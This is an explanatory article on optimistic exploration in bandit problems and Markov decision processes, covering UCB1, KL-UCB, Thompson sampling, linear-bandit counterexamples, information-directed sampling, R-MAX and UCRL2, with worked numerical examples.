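# Optimism in the face of uncertainty in planning and reinforcement learning, and when it fails

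## What does it mean to act optimistically under uncertainty?

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions while still learning what those actions do. An agent (a person or program that acts and receives rewards) considers every account of its surroundings consistent with the evidence so far. It picks the account under which it could earn the most reward, then does what would be best if that account were true. Control engineers and statisticians arrived at the rule separately in the 1980s. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) call it a key principle behind many theoretically efficient algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards.

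A farmer has grown the same wheat for years and gets 5 tonnes per hectare. A neighbour offers seed of a new variety that, as far as the farmer knows, could yield anything from 2 to 7 tonnes, with 4.5 a fair guess. A farmer who goes by that guess keeps the old wheat every year, since nothing happens to change the guess. An optimistic farmer compares the highest plausible yield, 7, with 5 and plants the new seed. If it yields about 3, the highest plausible yield drops below 5 after a harvest or two, and the farmer returns to the old wheat, having lost a few tonnes per hectare. If it yields 6.5, the farmer gains 1.5 tonnes per hectare every season from then on. The farmer discovers an overestimate by planting the new seed, but never discovers an underestimate that prevents planting.

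Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, state the rule in general form. The agent builds the set of environments consistent with its data (the plausible models), finds the most favourable one, and makes the decision that is optimal there. The set usually comes from an inequality that limits how far an average is likely to be from the true mean. For independent rewards between 0 and 1, the chance that the true mean exceeds the average of n trials by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). With 50 trials and ε = 0.2, this chance is at most about 2%, so an average of 0.4 gives an upper confidence bound of 0.6 at that level. After 200 trials with the same average, the bound falls to 0.5.

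To see why the rule helps, let B be the most the agent could earn in the true environment, H the most it could earn in the most favourable plausible one, and A what it earns on average by acting as if that favourable environment were the true one. If the true environment is among the plausible ones, H is at least B, so the agent's loss, B − A, is at most H − A, the gap between the predicted reward and the average reward it earns. The agent therefore loses nothing if there is no gap, and a large loss comes with rewards well below the prediction, which are evidence against the model.

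Sunehag and Hutter give the simplest version of this in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012). Their agent starts with a finite list of deterministic environments and follows the best policy for the one that offers the most reward. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent removes every environment inconsistent with its history and chooses again from the rest. If there are ten candidates and one is true, this can happen at most nine times.

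The argument has two hidden premises. The first is that acting on a mistaken optimistic belief will produce evidence against it soon enough to matter. If an action gives no feedback about its own worth, the agent can go on overestimating it indefinitely. The second is that the agent can still act well after the mistake. The farmer can go back to the old wheat next spring, but if the new seed carries a fungus that stays in the soil, harvests will be permanently smaller even though the farmer knows what went wrong. Theorists often state this second premise as an assumption. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), for instance, assumes that the agent can always recover from a single wrong action.

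### Optimism on purpose and overestimation by accident

The farmer is optimistic only in the choice of seed. The fair guess for the new wheat stayed at 4.5, so the farmer planted it while expecting it to do slightly worse. This differs from what psychologists call "optimism bias", the tendency of people to expect better outcomes than their experience warrants. A person with that bias may well stick to a familiar option because they think too highly of it. A gloomy farmer with a realistic range of yields can follow the rule as well as a cheerful one.

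Some learning algorithms also overrate actions without being designed to. Q-learning estimates the future reward from each action in each situation, and updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next situation. The highest of several noisy estimates is usually one with an upward error. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) analyze a case where m actions all have the same true value and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest is too high by an average of (m − 1)/(m + 1), which is a third for two actions and about 0.82 for ten.

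Van Hasselt and his co-authors call accidental overestimation of action values "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". A deliberate exploration bonus goes to options with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. The accidental errors appear after the updates, on actions the agent may have no reason to explore, and then spread backwards into the estimates for earlier situations. In practice they do harm by distorting the ranking of actions, which would stay the same if every value rose equally. When van Hasselt and his co-authors trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari video games, its scores in some games dropped as the overestimates appeared. Their remedy, Double DQN, improved both the estimates and the scores by using one network to pick the next action and an older copy of that network to evaluate it.

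This only partly fixed the problem, because the older copy shares many errors with the network it came from. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value estimates that evaluate each other's choices. Their algorithm beat Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games and overestimated less. An engineer can remove these errors and still deliberately add a bonus for untried actions.

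### Bandits, decision processes and planning

The farmer faces what statisticians call a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent chooses among several options, or arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. In the standard version, the rewards are independent draws, the agent sees only the reward of the arm it chose, and its choice doesn't affect the arms' later rewards.

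Often an action does change what comes next, and the usual model is then a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states and a set of actions, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state and reward. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total of future rewards from there, usually with a discount factor γ below 1:

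V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 10, while a single reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35. Some theorems concern the long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

An agent that knows the MDP can plan, which means computing the best actions without having to try them. The best value of a state is the highest value, over all actions, of the immediate reward plus γ times the average best value of the next state. Dynamic programming solves these equations for all states together. A learner doesn't know the probabilities and has to act to learn about them. It can build a model from its data and plan with it (model-based learning), or estimate values directly (model-free learning).

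Optimism is useful in planning even with a perfect model, because a planner with limited computing time is uncertain about the futures it hasn't examined. In *From Bandits to Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Munos splits a large search into a hierarchy of bandits and judges the result by the quality of the final solution for a given number of evaluations. A program that follows a losing line in its own simulation wastes some computing time but can start again from the top. Simulation therefore ensures that the planner can recover from a bad choice, but not that trying the choice will reveal that it is bad.

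### Which mistakes can the agent undo?

Picture a robot mower with three states: dock, lawn and ditch. One step takes it from the dock to the lawn or back, and one step takes it from the lawn into the ditch. If the ditch is shallow, one step also takes it out again. Every state is then reachable from every other under some policy, which makes this a communicating MDP. Its diameter D is the longest of the fastest journeys:

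D = the maximum, over pairs of states, of the minimum, over policies, of the expected number of steps between them

Here the diameter D is 2, the number of steps from the dock to the ditch. If the bank is slippery, so that each attempt to climb out succeeds one time in ten, the mower takes ten steps on average to get from the ditch to the lawn and eleven to reach the dock, which raises the diameter to 11. The mower can still undo the mistake, but doing so takes longer. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) defines an MDP as communicating if and only if its diameter is finite.

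If the sides are too steep to climb, the diameter is infinite. The MDP is then multichain, which means it may contain several regions with no way to get from one to another. The ditch is a trap, a set of states that the agent cannot leave and where it can get less reward than it could before it entered. From the bottom of the ditch, the lawn is an unreachable state because no policy leads there, even though it is still in the mower's description of the garden.

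An infinite diameter can also be harmless. If the mower rolls down a delivery ramp that it can never climb, the diameter is infinite because the mower can't return to the ramp, but it loses no reward as a result. Bartlett and Tewari's *REGAL* (2012) covers MDPs of this sort, called weakly communicating, and replaces the diameter in its regret bound with a smaller quantity. The diameter is still a standard measure of difficulty for communicating MDPs, and *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) uses the cube of the diameter in a simple upper bound on the unavoidable regret.

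### Four yardsticks

Regret is the reward an agent loses while it learns, compared with an optimal policy from the start. In a bandit whose best arm pays μ on average, if the arm chosen in round t pays μ(t) on average, the regret after n rounds is

R(n) = nμ − [μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(n)]

Simple regret ignores losses during exploration and measures only the loss from the action or plan finally recommended. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a trial of treatments for a severe disease with tests of a face cream. Every wrong treatment in the trial harms a patient, so cumulative regret is the right measure there. Simple regret suits the cream tests because the maker cares only about the formula that goes on sale.

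The sample complexity of exploration is the number of steps at which the agent acts noticeably worse than the best possible from its current state. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) credits this measure to Kakade's *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning* (2003). Theorems that bound this number are called PAC ("probably approximately correct") because the bound holds with high probability and for a chosen tolerance.

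An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the limit, it acts as well as is possible from the history it has produced. Lattimore and Hutter define a strong and a weak form in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). The strong form requires the agent's value to converge to the optimal value. The weak form requires this only on average over time, so the agent can still make infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the fraction of steps they take up approaches zero.

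These measures can give completely different results for the same behaviour. Suppose mowing the lawn gives a reward of 10 per step, and mowing the thin grass at the bottom of the steep ditch gives 1. A mower that starts on the lawn and drives over the edge on its first move collects 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, instead of 10 at every step. A second mower, on a lawn without a ditch, mows at every step except 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on without end, when it idles and earns 0.

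| Yardstick | Mower in the ditch | Mower that idles at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 … |
|---|---|---|
| Regret after 1,000 steps | 9,001, and 9 more with every further step | 100, and growing ever more slowly |
| Simple regret | 0, if it advises the next mower to avoid the edge | 0, if it recommends steady mowing |
| Sample complexity | 1 bad step | no finite limit |
| Asymptotic optimality | yes, from the second step on | only the weak grade |

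*AIXIjs* (2017) points out that once an agent has fallen into a trap, every policy counts as asymptotically optimal, because none can do better from there. The mower in the ditch therefore meets this standard, even though it does poorly when measured by regret.

Regret and sample complexity conflict even without traps. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that no algorithm can guarantee both expected regret that grows more slowly than time and a finite number of mistakes, at a small enough tolerance, on all two-armed bandits with win-or-lose rewards. An agent that stops testing the worse-looking arm after finitely many trials may have rejected the better arm, in which case it loses a fixed amount in every later round. To avoid this, it must try both arms infinitely often, and each trial of the worse arm is a mistake.

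In medicine, regret alone does not distinguish a few severe complications from many minor side effects, and an algorithm with an optimal regret bound may still give infinitely many patients the worst treatment. A PAC guarantee has a different weakness, because an agent can satisfy it with tolerance ε while falling short of optimal by ε/2 in every episode. Dann and his co-authors propose a stricter standard that limits mistakes at every tolerance at once, with high probability, and give an optimistic algorithm that meets it.

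Bubeck and colleagues prove that the smaller the regret an agent guarantees during its trials, the larger the simple regret it may be left with. An agent with the best possible regret tries the bad arms only about log n times in n rounds, so a misleading run of results has a fair chance of going uncorrected. Its simple regret shrinks at best like a power of n, whereas trying all arms equally often makes it shrink exponentially. This comparison applies to long runs, and with a small or moderate number of trials the low-regret strategy can give the better recommendation.

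### Where the idea came from

The bandit problem predates optimistic methods for solving it. Thompson studied it in 1933 as the problem of choosing which treatment to give the next patient in a clinical trial, and Robbins formulated the version with independent rewards in 1952. In control theory, Kumar and Becker published an optimistic method in 1982 for controlling unknown Markov chains. In statistics, Lai and Robbins introduced upper confidence bounds for bandits in 1985 and analysed how regret grows as the number of rounds approaches infinity.

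Kaelbling independently reached much the same method in 1993. Her version, called interval estimation, computes a confidence interval for each action and takes the action with the highest upper bound. She gave no regret analysis. Agrawal showed in 1995 that the theory needed only a suitable sequence of upper bounds on the unknown means, which made the approach far more general. In 2002 Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer proved a regret bound that holds after any finite number of rounds for UCB1, a rule that adds to each arm's average reward a bonus that shrinks as the arm is tried more often. In the same year Kearns and Singh, and separately Brafman and Tennenholtz, published finite-time guarantees for learning in whole MDPs.

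## Why does optimism work for repeated choices among fixed options, and when does it waste trials?

UCB1 reduces the optimistic rule to one line of arithmetic. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for bandits whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent first tries every option once. In each later round t it computes, for every option,

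index = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried that option and ln is the natural logarithm. It then takes the option with the highest index. Tree-search programs use the same kind of index, and learners in Markov decision processes add similar bonuses.

The average is the agent's best guess about the option, and the square root is the exploration bonus. Since n is under the root, the agent has to quadruple the number of trials to halve the bonus. The ln t slowly raises the bonus of an option that the agent leaves alone, so the agent never rules an option out permanently. For example, an option with 100 trials has a bonus of 0.37 in round 1,000 and 0.53 in round 1,000,000. The factor 2 sets the confidence level. With the bonus in place of ε, the bound e^(−2nε²) from the previous section becomes t^(−4). In round 1,000, for a given number of trials,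 the probability that the true mean lies above the index is therefore at most one in a trillion.

Suppose that by round 1,000 option A has averaged 0.6 over 900 trials and option B has averaged 0.5 over 100. A's bonus is √(13.8/900), or about 0.12, and B's is √(13.8/100), or about 0.37. Adding each bonus to its average gives indices of 0.72 for A and 0.87 for B, so the agent tries B. If B keeps averaging 0.5, the agent stays with it for about 180 rounds before A's index is higher again. If the averages are also the true means, the agent earns about 18 fewer units of reward over those rounds than it would have by choosing A.

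Optimism may seem to use too many trials on an option that already looks worse, but an agent that goes only by averages can abandon the better option after one unlucky trial. Suppose two options pay 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and otherwise 0, and the agent tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better option fails and the worse one succeeds. The better option's average then stays at 0, below the other's, so the agent never tries it again and loses an average of 0.1 per round forever.

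### Why regret grows only with the logarithm of time

The proof for UCB1 asks how a worse option could ever have the highest index. Let Δ be its gap, the difference between its true mean and the best option's. At least one of these must hold:

- the best option's index is below its true mean;
- the worse option's average is above its own true mean by more than its bonus;
- the worse option's bonus is larger than Δ/2.

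If none of them holds, the worse option's index is at most its true mean plus two bonuses. That sum is at most the best option's true mean, which is at most the best option's index, so the agent has no reason to choose the worse option.

The first two cases are failures of the confidence bounds. Each has a probability of at most t^(−4) for any given numbers of trials. Even after adding up over all the numbers of trials and all the rounds, the expected number of such failures stays below a constant. The third case ends once the agent has tried the worse option often enough to shrink its bonus to Δ/2, which takes 8 ln T/Δ² trials in a run of T rounds. Together these give the bound that Auer and colleagues proved:

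expected trials of a worse option ≤ 8 ln T/Δ² + 1 + π²/3

Each of these trials costs Δ on average, so the regret from that option is at most about 8 ln T/Δ.

With a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 11,060 trials in a million rounds, or 1.1% of them. A run ten times longer adds only about 1,840 trials. For a run of 1,000 rounds, however, the bound is useless because it is more than 5,500 trials, which exceeds the number of rounds.

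A smaller gap makes the options harder to tell apart but reduces the loss from each mistake. The regret from one worse option is at most TΔ, the loss from choosing it every time, and also at most about 8 ln T/Δ. Both bounds equal √(8T ln T) when Δ = √(8 ln T/T). The worst-case regret over all gaps is therefore of order √T, ignoring the logarithmic factor. For a million rounds, the bound is about 10,500, or roughly 0.01 per round.

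### How few trials could be enough?

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, had already found a limit that no sensible algorithm can beat. An algorithm is consistent if, on every problem of the kind it is meant for, its regret eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of T. This condition excludes the agent that always picks option A, which has no regret when A happens to be best. For rewards of 0 or 1, a consistent algorithm must in the long run try an option with mean p, when the best has mean q, at least ln T/K(p, q) times, where

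K(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one trial gives, on average, against the hypothesis that the option's mean is q when it is really p. The bound comes from comparing the actual world with a second one that differs only in that the worse option is slightly better than the original best. Only trials of that option can provide evidence about which world the agent is in. An agent with low regret in both worlds must keep the probability of confusing them to about 1/T. This requires about ln T units of evidence, and each trial of the option provides K(p, q) units on average.

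For means of 0.5 and 0.6, K is 0.0204, so the agent needs at least about 49 ln T trials. The bound proved above for UCB1 is 800 ln T, which is pessimistic. *Thompson Sampling* (Kaufmann, Korda and Munos, 2012) gives about 2 ln T/Δ² for the leading term in UCB1's analysis, or 200 ln T here, which is still four times the minimum. The excess can be larger when rewards are rare. With means of 0.01 and 0.11, the gap is again 0.1, but the minimum drops to about 12 ln T because a difference is easier to detect when outcomes rarely vary. UCB1's bonus depends only on the number of trials and the round, so it doesn't shrink when outcomes vary less.

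KL-UCB, introduced in 2011, does so by using the divergence itself to decide which means are still plausible. In the form that Kaufmann and colleagues give, an option's index is the largest x for which

n × K(average, x) ≤ ln t + ln ln T

For options A and B above, with a planned run of 10,000 rounds, the KL-UCB indices are about 0.67 and 0.70. KL-UCB therefore also tries B, but if B's average stays the same, it returns to A after about 50 more trials, compared with 180 for UCB1. In the limit, KL-UCB meets the Lai–Robbins bound exactly. Lai had already developed asymptotically optimal upper confidence bounds for a broad family of reward distributions in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (1987). For separate options, optimism with the right confidence bounds wastes as few trials as any consistent method can, to leading order.

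### Thompson sampling

Thompson's 1933 method explores by random sampling instead of adding a bonus. The agent keeps a probability distribution over each option's mean, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the option with the highest draw. Its chance of picking an option therefore equals the probability, under its current beliefs, that the option is best. If A and B give rewards of 0 or 1 and the agent began by treating all means as equally likely, it has about a 3% chance of picking B in round 1,001, whereas UCB1 would be certain to pick B.

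In 2012, Kaufmann and colleagues settled an open question by proving that this method meets the Lai–Robbins bound for rewards of 0 or 1. In their simulations, it also did better than KL-UCB. The usual proof for optimistic rules fails here because its first step relies on an upper confidence bound almost never falling below the true mean, while a random draw for the best option does so about half the time. Kaufmann and colleagues had to show instead that the agent is very unlikely to neglect the best option for long.

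Thompson sampling's randomness can make the data harder to analyse afterwards. Experimenters may want a confidence interval for each option once the experiment is over, and the standard formulas work if the number of trials per option settles near a predictable value. Under plain Thompson sampling it may not, especially when several options tie for best. Regret is the same however the agent divides its trials among the tied options, and the division can stay random however long the run. In *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference*, Yan and Zhong (2026) prove that adding optimism solves this problem. The agent can either draw from wider distributions or add a bonus to their centres, and in both cases the tied options end up with equal shares of the trials. Both methods increase the number of trials of the worse options, by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer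 likes.

*A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) identifies a different weakness in Thompson sampling. With two options, the method amounts to minimising the next round's squared regret plus a term that rewards exploration. With more than two, it in effect repeats the two-option calculation for each option, which may not work well. The paper proposes a correction.

### When the worst option is the one worth trying

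In a linear bandit, unlike in the problems discussed so far, a trial of one option can also reveal something about the others. Each option is described by a known list of numbers, x, and its average reward is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by its own unknown weight from a list θ. For example, a farmer might describe fertilisers by their nitrogen and potash content and try to learn how much a unit of each adds to the harvest. An optimistic agent keeps a set of plausible weights, usually an ellipsoid around its best estimate, and picks the option with the highest average reward possible under any weights in the set.

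Suppose the farmer has three fertilisers:

- pure nitrogen, (1, 0)
- pure potash, (0, 1)
- a blend, (1 − ε, 2ε), which for ε = 0.01 is (0.99, 0.02)

The true weights are (1, 0), so nitrogen adds 1 tonne per unit and potash adds nothing. Pure nitrogen yields 1, the blend 0.99 and pure potash 0. The farmer soon learns the value of nitrogen by using it on most plots. The blend beats pure nitrogen only if potash is worth more than 0.5, so the farmer needs to rule out a value that high.

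If potash were worth 0.5 instead of 0, a plot of pure potash would yield 0.5 more. On a plot of the blend, the difference would be only 0.01. If the noise in each harvest has variance 1, the evidence from a plot is half the square of this difference, or 0.125 for pure potash and 0.00005 for the blend. A plot of pure potash therefore gives 2,500 times as much evidence but loses 100 times as much yield (1 tonne instead of 0.01). To collect ln T units of evidence, the farmer loses 8 ln T tonnes with pure potash or 200 ln T with the blend.

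An optimistic farmer takes the highest plausible value for potash to be √(2 ln T/m), where m is the evidence so far, measured in plots of pure potash. The farmer uses pure potash only while this value exceeds 1, since only then might it beat nitrogen, and so stops at m = 2 ln T. The blend stays attractive until the value drops to 0.5, at m = 8 ln T. The remaining 6 ln T of evidence has to come from the blend, and it takes 2,500 plots of the blend to provide as much evidence as one plot of pure potash.

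| Strategy, with ε = 0.01 | Plots of pure potash | Plots of the blend | Tonnes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible in the long run | 8 ln T | a negligible number | 8 ln T |
| Idealised optimist | 2 ln T | 15,000 ln T | 152 ln T |
| Upper confidence bounds that ignore the shared weights | 2 ln T | 20,000 ln T | 202 ln T |

Over a million plots, the losses are about 110, 2,100 and 2,800 tonnes. The optimist gains little from knowing how the fertilisers are related, because the rule ranks trials only by the reward they might bring.

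In *The End of Optimism?*, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016) turned this example into a theorem about every optimistic algorithm of the usual kind. They assume that the agent's set of plausible weights (its confidence set) contains the true weights except with probability of order 1/T, and that the set lies inside an ellipse whose squared radius is α ln T for some constant α. Without some condition like this, one could define the set to produce any behaviour. They put the blend at (1 − ε, 8αε), so the blend wins if potash is worth more than about 1/(8α).

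After about 4α ln T trials of pure potash, its highest plausible reward is at most 1, while nitrogen's is at least 1, so the optimist stops using potash. But showing that the blend is worse would take 128α² ln T trials of potash. To be consistent, the optimist has to get the rest of its evidence from the blend, which takes on the order of ln T/ε² trials, each adding ε to its regret. Its regret is therefore at least of order ln T/ε, while the best achievable is 128α² ln T. With α fixed, the ratio between them grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

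Thompson sampling fails on the same example. The agent draws a set of weights at random and picks pure potash only if the drawn value of potash is higher than that of nitrogen. After on the order of α ln T potash trials, this has almost no chance of happening, so the agent has to learn from the blend.

For the instance with 2ε, Lattimore and Szepesvári's general formula gives a best possible regret of 8 ln T. Removing the potash option, the worst on the list, raises this to 2 ln T/ε, which is 25 times as large when ε = 0.01. Lattimore and Szepesvári also describe an algorithm that reaches the best rate. It tries a few well-spread options to get rough estimates, uses them to compute how often to try each option, and follows that plan. If later data contradict the estimates, it discards everything and switches to ordinary upper confidence bounds. They call this strategy "extraordinarily naive"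 and don't claim that it performs well in runs of realistic length.

### Paying for information

Information-directed sampling is a more practical answer. Russo and Van Roy proposed it in *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014). In each round the agent chooses the probabilities with which it will take each option so as to minimise

(expected regret of this round)² / (expected information gained about which option is best)

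An option can therefore be worth choosing because it is good or because it is informative. In the fertiliser example, suppose the farmer overestimates every option's regret by 0.05 to allow for remaining uncertainty. Nitrogen alone gives no information about potash, so its ratio is infinite. The blend alone has a ratio of 0.06²/0.00005 = 72. Using potash on 5% of plots and nitrogen on the rest gives the minimum ratio, 0.1²/(0.05 × 0.125) = 1.6. The share of potash falls as the uncertainty shrinks. If the allowance falls to 0.01, the farmer uses potash on 1% of plots.

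Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling*, built a version for linear bandits that measures information by how well a trial would rule out the nearest rival set of weights. They proved that it reaches the best possible long-run rate and that its worst-case regret is of order d√T ln T, where d is the number of weights. The long-run result requires a single best option, and the algorithm has to discard the data from rounds in which it is already confident. (Their paper gives the constant for the 2ε example as 64, but its own formula yields 8, in agreement with Lattimore and Szepesvári.)

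They then simulated the example with ε = 0.01 and a noise variance of 0.1, for a million rounds and 100 runs. The regret of LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm, kept growing at a worse logarithmic rate than the optimal one. Two versions of information-directed sampling reached the optimal rate at around round 100,000 and finished with much lower regret. But the example was built to expose the flaw. On randomly drawn sets of six options, LinUCB did about as well as the other two algorithms, so the flaw may have little effect in typical problems.

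Kirschner and colleagues found that Thompson sampling did much better across their benchmarks than both LinUCB and their own method at the default settings, even though it provably cannot achieve the optimal rate. The default confidence bounds are wide, and narrowing them greatly improved the other methods. A Bayesian form of information-directed sampling did best, with about half the regret of its best non-Bayesian rival on the fertiliser example. However, it took 25 times as long as Thompson sampling on small problems and 80 times as long on larger ones.

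Bian and Tan (2024), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits*, ran the same example for a million rounds with ε at 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. They tried 20 widths of the confidence bounds for each algorithm and reported the best. Even with this tuning, LinUCB and linear Thompson sampling did much worse than the paper's own algorithm, LinIMED, whose best version was comparable to information-directed sampling. LinIMED chooses the option with the lowest score, which is the option's squared estimated gap divided by its uncertainty, plus a term that favours uncertain options. The first term resembles the ratio above but takes less computation. The evidence is modest, with only ten runs per setting, but it agrees with the theorem.

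### What the counterexample leaves intact

The theorem describes how fast regret grows on one fixed problem as T goes to infinity. On a short run, the optimist may lose less than the plan that is best in the long run. With 1,000 plots and ε = 0.01, the idealised optimist loses about 14 tonnes on pure potash and at most 10 on the blend, while the long-run plan loses 55 on potash alone. The blend is so close to nitrogen that a farmer with few plots has little reason to find out which is better.

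Worst-case bounds allow for this, because they take the most damaging ε for each length of run. Judged by them, optimism is close to the best possible. Bian and Tan compare the known bounds for d weights and K options, which are as follows up to constant factors (and further logarithms for Thompson sampling):

| Method for linear bandits | Worst-case regret | Best long-run rate on every problem? |
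|---|---|---|
| Optimism, with standard confidence sets | d√T ln T | no |
| Thompson sampling, with widened distributions | the smaller of d√(dT) and d√(T ln K) | no |
| Information-directed sampling, Kirschner and colleagues' version | d√T ln T | yes |

Optimism has a better guarantee than Thompson sampling, the other older method. *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)* (2025) reports that Thompson sampling has regret of order d√T on average over problems drawn from the agent's prior beliefs. But researchers have found fixed problems where its regret grows in proportion to T unless the designer widens the distributions it draws from.

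All these bounds assume that the agent sees the reward of whatever it chooses. Lattimore and Szepesvári point to an older and more general setting, called partial monitoring, where the agent may not see it. For example, a factory inspector who can learn whether a part is sound only by breaking it gets no feedback from letting parts through. If the inspector overrates letting parts through, nothing will correct the mistake, and optimism can fail even by the worst-case standard. Information-directed sampling can still choose to break a part to learn whether it is sound, and Kirschner and colleagues report that this method attains the best possible worst-case rate in every partial monitoring problem with linear rewards.

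## How does optimism work when actions change the situation?

In a bandit problem, the agent can try any option in any round. In a Markov decision process, the action it knows least about may be many steps away, and there may be no reward along the way, so a bonus on immediate rewards doesn't get the agent there.

Suppose an agent moves through a corridor of 20 cells and can go forward or back in each one. Going forward takes it to the next cell and gives no reward, except in the last cell, where it gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to the first cell. Going back always gives a reward of 0.01 and returns the agent to the first cell. The best policy is always to go forward, which gives an average reward of 0.05 per step, five times as much as always going back.

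An agent that flips a coin for each action needs 20 forward moves in a row, which takes 2²¹ − 2 steps on average, or about 2.1 million. Each extra cell doubles the wait. Random exploration is this slow because one wrong move undoes all the progress. If a wrong move set the agent back only one cell, the average would be 420 steps. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) gives this exponential delay as the reason for directing exploration towards what the agent doesn't know.

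Running UCB1 separately in every cell, on immediate rewards alone, is no better. The two actions' rewards usually differ by only 0.01, so for a long time UCB1 tries them about equally often. The agent then reaches each cell half as often as the one before, and collects the large reward about once in every million visits to the first cell. More data make things worse, because UCB1 learns to prefer back, which gives the larger immediate reward in 19 of the 20 cells. To do better, the agent has to plan several steps ahead, so that its optimism about an untried action also raises its estimate of the value of every cell leading to that action.

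### R-MAX: unknown actions pay the maximum

Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-max*, do this with a deliberately false model. Each pair of a state and an action has a label, known or unknown. In the model, an unknown pair pays the highest possible reward, R_max, and leads to an imaginary state that pays R_max forever. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Compute the policy that earns the most over the next T steps in the model.
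2. Follow it for T steps, or until a pair becomes known.
3. Record what each action paid and where it led.
4. After enough trials of a pair, mark it as known and replace its imaginary outcome with the observed reward and frequencies.

In the corridor, where every action always has the same result, one trial per pair is enough. Let T be 80, and suppose the agent has tried everything except going forward from cell 20. In its model, that action gives a reward of 1, and so does every step after it. From cell 20 the agent therefore expects a total reward of 80 over the next 80 steps. From cell 10 it expects 70, because the ten steps to cell 20 give no reward, and from cell 1 it expects 61. Going back on all 80 steps would give only 0.8, so the agent goes forward, even though no forward move has ever given a reward.

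If the optimistic agent tries back before forward in every new cell, it takes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 steps to test the back moves and 20 more to walk to the reward. The total is 230 steps, compared with an average of 2.1 million for the coin-flipper.

Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that at any time the R-MAX policy either earns close to the optimum or has a fair chance of trying something unknown. Suppose for simplicity that the model is exact for known pairs. Its promised reward is at least the true optimum, since it pays at least as much as the real environment everywhere. The promised and actual rewards can differ only on runs that hit an unknown pair, and then by at most R_max per step on average. Hence

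optimal average reward − actual average reward ≤ R_max × probability of trying an unknown pair within T steps

If that probability is below α/R_max, the agent loses less than α per step. If it is higher, the agent soon gains data about an unknown pair, which can happen only a limited number of times. The agent doesn't need to know whether it is exploring or exploiting, whereas Kearns and Singh's earlier algorithm E³ explicitly chooses between the two. Brafman and Tennenholtz avoided an explicit choice because R-MAX also covers two-player games, where an opponent can keep the agent away from unknown states.

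The number of trials the proof requires is polynomial in the size of the problem but enormous. For the corridor, with T = 80 and a tolerance of 0.01, it is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ for each pair. R-MAX also ignores its data about where an action leads until the number of trials reaches a threshold. If the threshold is 100, the agent plans after 99 trials as though it had no such data.

### UCRL2: choosing the model and the policy together

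Strehl and Littman's model-based interval estimation, or MBIE (2005), uses the data from the start. It computes confidence intervals for the rewards and transition probabilities and plans with the most favourable values inside them. A simpler variant, MBIE-EB, adds a bonus proportional to 1/√n to the reward of a state-action pair that has been tried n times.

MBIE's guarantees are for discounted rewards, and they compare the agent with the best policy from the states the agent visits. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) point out in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can do well by this measure without ever moving to the states where an optimal policy would earn its reward. The guarantee for their algorithm, UCRL2, compares the agent's reward with the long-run average reward of an optimal policy.

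UCRL2 divides time into episodes of varying length, without resetting the environment between them. At the start of an episode it computes the average reward and the observed transition frequencies for each pair. Its plausible models are all MDPs close enough to these estimates. With S states, A actions per state, n trials of a pair and a permitted failure probability δ, the transition probabilities may differ from the frequencies by a total of at most

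√(14 S ln(2At/δ) / n)

at time t. The agent then looks for the plausible model and the policy that together give the highest average reward, and follows that policy for the rest of the episode.

There are infinitely many plausible models, but the search is manageable because the planner can choose a model as it chooses actions. In each state it picks an action together with the most favourable plausible probabilities for that action's outcomes. Suppose an action has led to states worth 10, 6 and 0 in 50%, 30% and 20% of trials, and the plausible probabilities can differ from these frequencies by a total of 0.2. The planner shifts a probability of 0.1 from the worst state to the best, giving 60%, 30% and 10%, which raises the expected value from 6.8 to 7.8. For an untried action, the permitted difference is so large that the planner can assume the action leads straight to the best state of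 all. Repeating this calculation, which Jaksch and colleagues call extended value iteration, passes optimistic values backwards from state to state, as in R-MAX.

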